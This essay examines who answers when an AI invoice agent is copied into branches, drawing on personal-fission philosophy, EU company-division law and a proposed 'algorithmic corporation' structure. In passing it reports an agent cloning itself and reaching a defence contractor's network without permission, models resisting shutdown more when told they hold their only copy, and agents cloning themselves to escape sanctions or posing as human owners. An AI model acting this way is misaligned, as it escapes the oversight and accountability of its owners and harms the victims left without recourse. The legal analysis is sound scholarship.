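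Suppose that S2 alone pays a wrong account at step 160. S2 made the payment whether the copying was budding or fission, but the two descriptions differ over S1. If S1 is the parent, we might hold it answerable for S2, as we hold a supervisor answerable for an assistant. But the operator made the copy, and S1 may not know that S2 exists, so being the parent is a weak reason by itself. If S1 and S2 are siblings, S1 has no connection to the payment. S1 has paid the wrong account only on the multiplying model, which treats S1 and S2 as one agent.

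Finally, suppose each branch makes small payments totalling 70 units. Each stays within the limit of 100 in its own record, but the company meant to spend at most 100 and has spent 140. If the fork was a budding and S1 kept the whole budget, all of S2's 70 units were unauthorised and S1 did nothing wrong. If it was a binary fission and the branches had equal claims, each could spend 50 and overspent by 20. Under the multiplying model, one agent overspent by 40. A shared ledger would have blocked the payment that took the total past 100, but without one neither branch could have noticed the overspending. The person who forked the agent without dividing the budget seems more responsible than either branch.

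### When one owner answers for every copy

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns duties to everyone along the chain from the model to its tools, but gives an agent's owner "the ultimate responsibility for its agents". If that is right, the company answers for S1, S2 and every later copy, and outsiders, such as a supplier waiting to be paid, don't need to know which one is the original.

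This works well for the invoice agent. The company owned the agent before the fork and owns both branches afterwards, so a supplier can pursue the company in all three cases. The company can't excuse itself by showing that a copy made the mistake or that the original has ended. It must still decide which branch to stop, and for that it needs to know which records contain the error.

The reply assumes that there is one identifiable owner who can pay. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) considers whether the owner, the user who triggered an action or the organisation that deployed the agent should be responsible, and concludes that under current designs responsibility can be neither clearly assigned nor enforced. If a contractor forks the invoice agent on another firm's server, the owner, the user and the deployer are three different parties, and each can blame the others.

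According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent can already copy itself without anyone registering the copies or recording the legal authority under which each acts. The responsible person then has to oversee all of them, although even one agent working at machine speed is too fast for that person to oversee. Making the person pay would compensate the victims but might do little to prevent the next mistake.

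The reply is weakest when copies change owners. Suppose the company sells S2 to another firm at step 155. Some questions still have easy answers. If the agent agreed at step 130, on the company's behalf, to pay a supplier by Friday, the company owes that money. The buyer doesn't take on the debt by acquiring a record of the conversation.

It is harder to say who is responsible for a misread account number. Suppose the agent misreads the number at step 140, while the seller still owns the agent, and at step 160 the buyer is running S2, which uses the wrong number and sends the buyer's money to the wrong place. If S1 is the original, the seller still has the agent that made the mistake, and the buyer has some grounds for asking the seller to cover the loss. If both branches are successors, each firm has a successor of that agent, and the buyer's claim looks weaker.

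The two firms could settle this in their contract, but the contract may refer only to "the agent". If it transfers "the invoice agent" without giving a session ID, the firms may disagree about whether the seller can keep S1 running. If the buyer paid extra for the agent's history of accurate work, they may disagree about whether S2 has that history or started its own at step 150. They would then need a default rule about what a copy inherits.

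### Guilt, promises and debts after a person divides

Philosophers have considered the same problem for people. Suppose someone robs a bank and then divides into two people, each with the robber's memories and character. Many philosophers accept that people can be responsible only for what they themselves did. If the robber ceased to exist in the division, it seems to follow that neither successor is guilty, and a criminal could escape punishment by dividing. Few people would accept that conclusion, so they must reject some part of the argument.

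One option is to deny that responsibility requires identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes this reply for a robber who splits in two. Neither successor is identical with the robber, but both are fully psychologically continuous with the robber. If that continuity makes an action one's own, both own the robbery.

Sebo (2015), in *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, considers a theory on which every agent lasts only a few seconds. Sebo argues that we would still be responsible for most or all of our past actions, because someone can be complicit in an act, open to criticism for it or liable for it without being the agent who did it. Division adds no special difficulty on this theory, since no agent lasts long anyway. The theory fits software agents fairly well, because S1 at step 151 is also a new call to a model with an old record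 as input.

Another option is to keep the link and allow identity to branch, so that both successors are the robber. In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, Walker (2020) considers computer emulations of people and molecule-for-molecule duplicates, and defends branching because of its implications for legal and moral responsibility. This view is close to the multiplying model, so its defenders need an answer to Sober's argument that one thing can't be two. They could say that the successors are one person, as two printed copies are one novel. On Lewis's view, both successors are also responsible, but neither inherits the responsibility, because two people shared the body that robbed the bank and both did it.

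One objection to punishing both successors in full is that if the robbery deserves ten years, they will serve twenty between them for one crime. A defender can reply that two people who rob a bank together each serve a full sentence. That reply fits Lewis's view, on which there were two robbers, better than the views on which there was one. Someone might also object that neither successor chose the robbery as a separate person, but a robber who never divided can't go back and prevent the crime either, and is still held responsible.

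Effingham (2022), in *Fission Theories of Original Guilt*, calls the principle "Successor Responsibility" and uses it to defend the doctrine that everyone is guilty of Adam's sin, on the theory that we are all his successors by fission. Anyone who finds that conclusion hard to believe has reason to think guilt weakens as it passes on, or passes only to successors closely connected to the wrongdoer.

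Promises and debts differ from guilt, because two people can both be fully guilty, but a lender who lent 100 should not get back 200. The natural rule is joint and several liability, under which both successors owe the whole debt and the lender collects it once. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) applies a similar rule to copied agents in one of three designs for a market in agent services. A copy inherits its source's standing commitment but not its money. Each task creates one duty, which the whole lineage holds jointly. Once the member bound to the task has done it and someone has verified the work, the duty ends for the whole lineage, and only that member can claim the payment.

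Under this rule, S1 and S2 would both have a duty to see the invoices paid, and either could end that duty. One of the other two designs in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* treats the same copy as an independent supplier with its own account. The other treats it as a temporary worker with no account, whose work belongs to the original owner. The copy does the same work in all three designs, so we can't tell from its technical record who should be paid or who was obliged to do the work.

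### Companies that divide

Legislators have already written rules for dividing a debtor. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2017/1132 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), a company can divide across national borders in three ways. In a full division, it transfers all its assets and liabilities to two or more new companies and ceases to exist, as on the death model. In a partial division, it transfers only some of them and carries on with the rest, as in budding. In a division by separation, it also survives, but it receives the shares in the new company, which becomes its subsidiary.

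Before any of these divisions, the directors must draw up a plan that describes the assets and liabilities and allocates them between the companies. Two rules protect creditors if the plan doesn't work or is incomplete:

| | Full division | Partial division |
|---|---|---|
| The company to which the plan gave a debt doesn't pay it | The other new companies must pay | The old company and any other new ones must pay |
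| The plan omits a debt and nobody can infer who should have it | The new companies share it | The old and new companies share it |

In the first row, each company is liable only up to the value of the net assets it received or kept. In the second row, the companies share the debt in proportion to those net assets.

Suppose a company divides into X and Y, with net assets of 60 and 40, and the plan assigns Y a debt of 50. Y fails after paying 20 of it. X must then pay the other 30, which is below its limit of 60. If the plan also omitted a debt of 30, X would owe 18 of it and Y 12. The figures are the same if X is the old company, continuing after a partial division, so the creditor's protection does not depend on whether the original survived.

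The directive's rules for public companies that divide within one country differ in some details. The company normally ceases to exist, but EU member states may permit divisions in which it survives, and the other rules still apply to those. If the plan omits a debt, each company that received assets is liable for all of it, so a creditor could collect the whole 30 from either X or Y. Member states may limit each company's liability to the net assets it received.

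Whether the old company survives can still affect who gets an asset that the plan omits. Under the Italian rules, the old company keeps the asset if it survives, and in a full division the new companies share it in proportion to their net assets. For the invoice agent, the first rule would leave the manager's forgotten approval with S1. The second would give each branch part of an approval that nobody can split, so a fork modelled on a full division needs a decision beforehand about who holds it.

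The main court case about omitted debts is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *LivaNova plc v Ministero dell'Economia e delle Finanze* (2024). In 2003 the Italian company SNIA transferred its biomedical business to a new company, Sorin, and continued to exist. SNIA's chemical subsidiaries had polluted three industrial sites over almost a century, and the Italian state later sued for the damage. Sorin became LivaNova in 2015, during the case. In 2021 a Milan court ordered LivaNova, although its own business was medical, to pay about €453.6 million, within the limits of the assets it had received.

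LivaNova appealed, and the Italian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether omitted liabilities include damage that nobody had established at the time of the division. The Court, interpreting an earlier directive with the same rule, held that they do if the damage results from the old company's conduct before the division. Otherwise a company could escape the consequences of an offence by dividing before anyone had calculated the cost. National law decides cases where the damage comes from later conduct that developed out of the earlier conduct. The Italian Supreme Court has since sent the case back to the appeal court to finalise the amount, according to Reuters' *LivaNova PLC Faces Ongoing Legal Battle Over Environmental Liabilities*, and LivaNova recorded a liability of €333.3 million.

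By the same reasoning, S2 would share liability for a wrong payment at step 140, even though S1 survived and S2 never made the payment. S2's liability for the misread account number is less clear. The misreading came before the fork, but S2's payment at step 160 is a new act that developed out of it, and the Court left that kind of case to national law.

The comparison with dividing a company has limits. An agent normally owns nothing, so if its liability were limited to its net assets, the limit would be zero and the claim would fall on its owner. Companies also divide slowly. In a cross-border division, dissatisfied creditors have three months after the plan is published to ask the authorities for safeguards, whereas software can clone an agent in about a second. An operator could get some of the benefit of a division plan by writing one in advance that covers every fork and includes a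 rule for anything it omits.

### A company for the agents themselves

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose giving groups of AI agents a legal form similar to a company. In their opening example, a user lets a Claude agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from other companies and an AI-powered mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in the group used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude that approved the connection. It is unclear whether the eighteen Claudes were one agent or eighteen.

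Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects each action by an AI to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity divides AIs into lasting agents with coherent goals. Holding the owner responsible for what every copy does requires only thin identity.

Arbel and colleagues think that holding only people and companies liable for what AIs do isn't enough. They compare it to a legal system in which, if a Wal-Mart employee committed murder, Wal-Mart would be liable but the employee never would. The employee knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out, while the employer can't watch everyone. They expect capable AIs to respond to penalties too, whether or not the AIs are conscious, because a penalty such as losing money makes their goals harder to achieve.

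A penalty works only if it affects the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always punishes Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to obey the law. If each twin is happy whenever either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can continue, and only punishing both will work. Whether the law should treat the twins as one agent or two therefore depends on what they want.

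For the invoice agent, suspending S1 will deter S2 only if S2 cares what happens to S1. The evidence on this is mixed. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models resisted shutdown more when told that the computer held their only copy, which suggests that other copies matter to them. Hao and Ho's untrained models almost always called an identical deployment a different individual, but a model might value a copy without regarding it as itself.

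Copies make counting harder partly because they can differ in how much they share with the source. An operator may copy only the weights, the weights and the standing instructions, or the whole conversation. Copies may also behave alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues ask which copy would be the original, but their proposal does not require an answer.

One proposal would create a legal entity called an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI with the A-corp's master key could act for it and issue tokens with narrower permissions. One copy might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A public registry would list the owners and the keys, so a bank could check a token before accepting a payment. Any action taken with a valid credential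 would count as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp couldn't argue in its defense that a copy acted without its approval.

If the invoice agent ran inside an A-corp, a supplier would not need to know which branch was the original. The A-corp would be responsible for a wrong payment at step 140 or step 160, and for payments that together exceeded the budget. If the company sold S2, the old A-corp would keep its debts, and S2 would have only the money and permissions that its new owner's A-corp gave it.

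Someone inside the A-corp still has to decide which copy holds the master key. If S1 keeps it and gives S2 a token, the fork is budding in terms of authority. If an operator clones the whole environment, including the key, both branches can spend everything the A-corp owns, and its records will show the same key for both. The law could still hold the A-corp responsible, but its managers would not know which branch had acted.

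Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs to work out for themselves which copies to share a key with. An agent that wants users to get help, no matter who helps them, can safely share its key with an exact copy, but an agent that wants to do the helping itself won't share, because the copy would compete with it for the A-corp's money. A-corps that share keys badly will lose their money and disappear, so over time the survivors should be groups with coherent goals.

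This argument seems too optimistic about the short run. If two rival copies empty an account, unpaid suppliers bear part of the cost of that selection. The argument also depends on the AIs having a lasting interest in the A-corp's money, and an agent that only has to finish one batch of invoices has little reason to care what is left afterwards. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the human owner might take all the profits, but they think some owners would let productive AIs keep a share.

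Another objection is that owners would lose no more than they had invested unless a court found grounds to go further, such as fraud or an A-corp with too little capital. An owner could put a risky copy in a poorly funded A-corp and leave its victims with almost nothing. Arbel and colleagues prefer limited liability partly because it would encourage owners to register, but they would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed. They also want registration to become compulsory eventually, because someone hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its credentials.

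Copying may also help an agent escape a penalty. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials, and compares this to a "phoenix company", which a business sets up to avoid its liabilities. The European rules on cross-border divisions require the authorities to block a division meant to evade the law. With A-corps, the obstacles would be the cost of registering and funding a new one and the duty of banks and other businesses to check credentials.

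Those checks work only if the registered owner is a real person. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent passes every test for being a human owner and inherits itself when its actual owner dies. The registry then shows a verified person with complete paperwork. If such an agent ran an A-corp, its victims could still claim whatever the A-corp owned, but they would have no human owner to sue for the rest.
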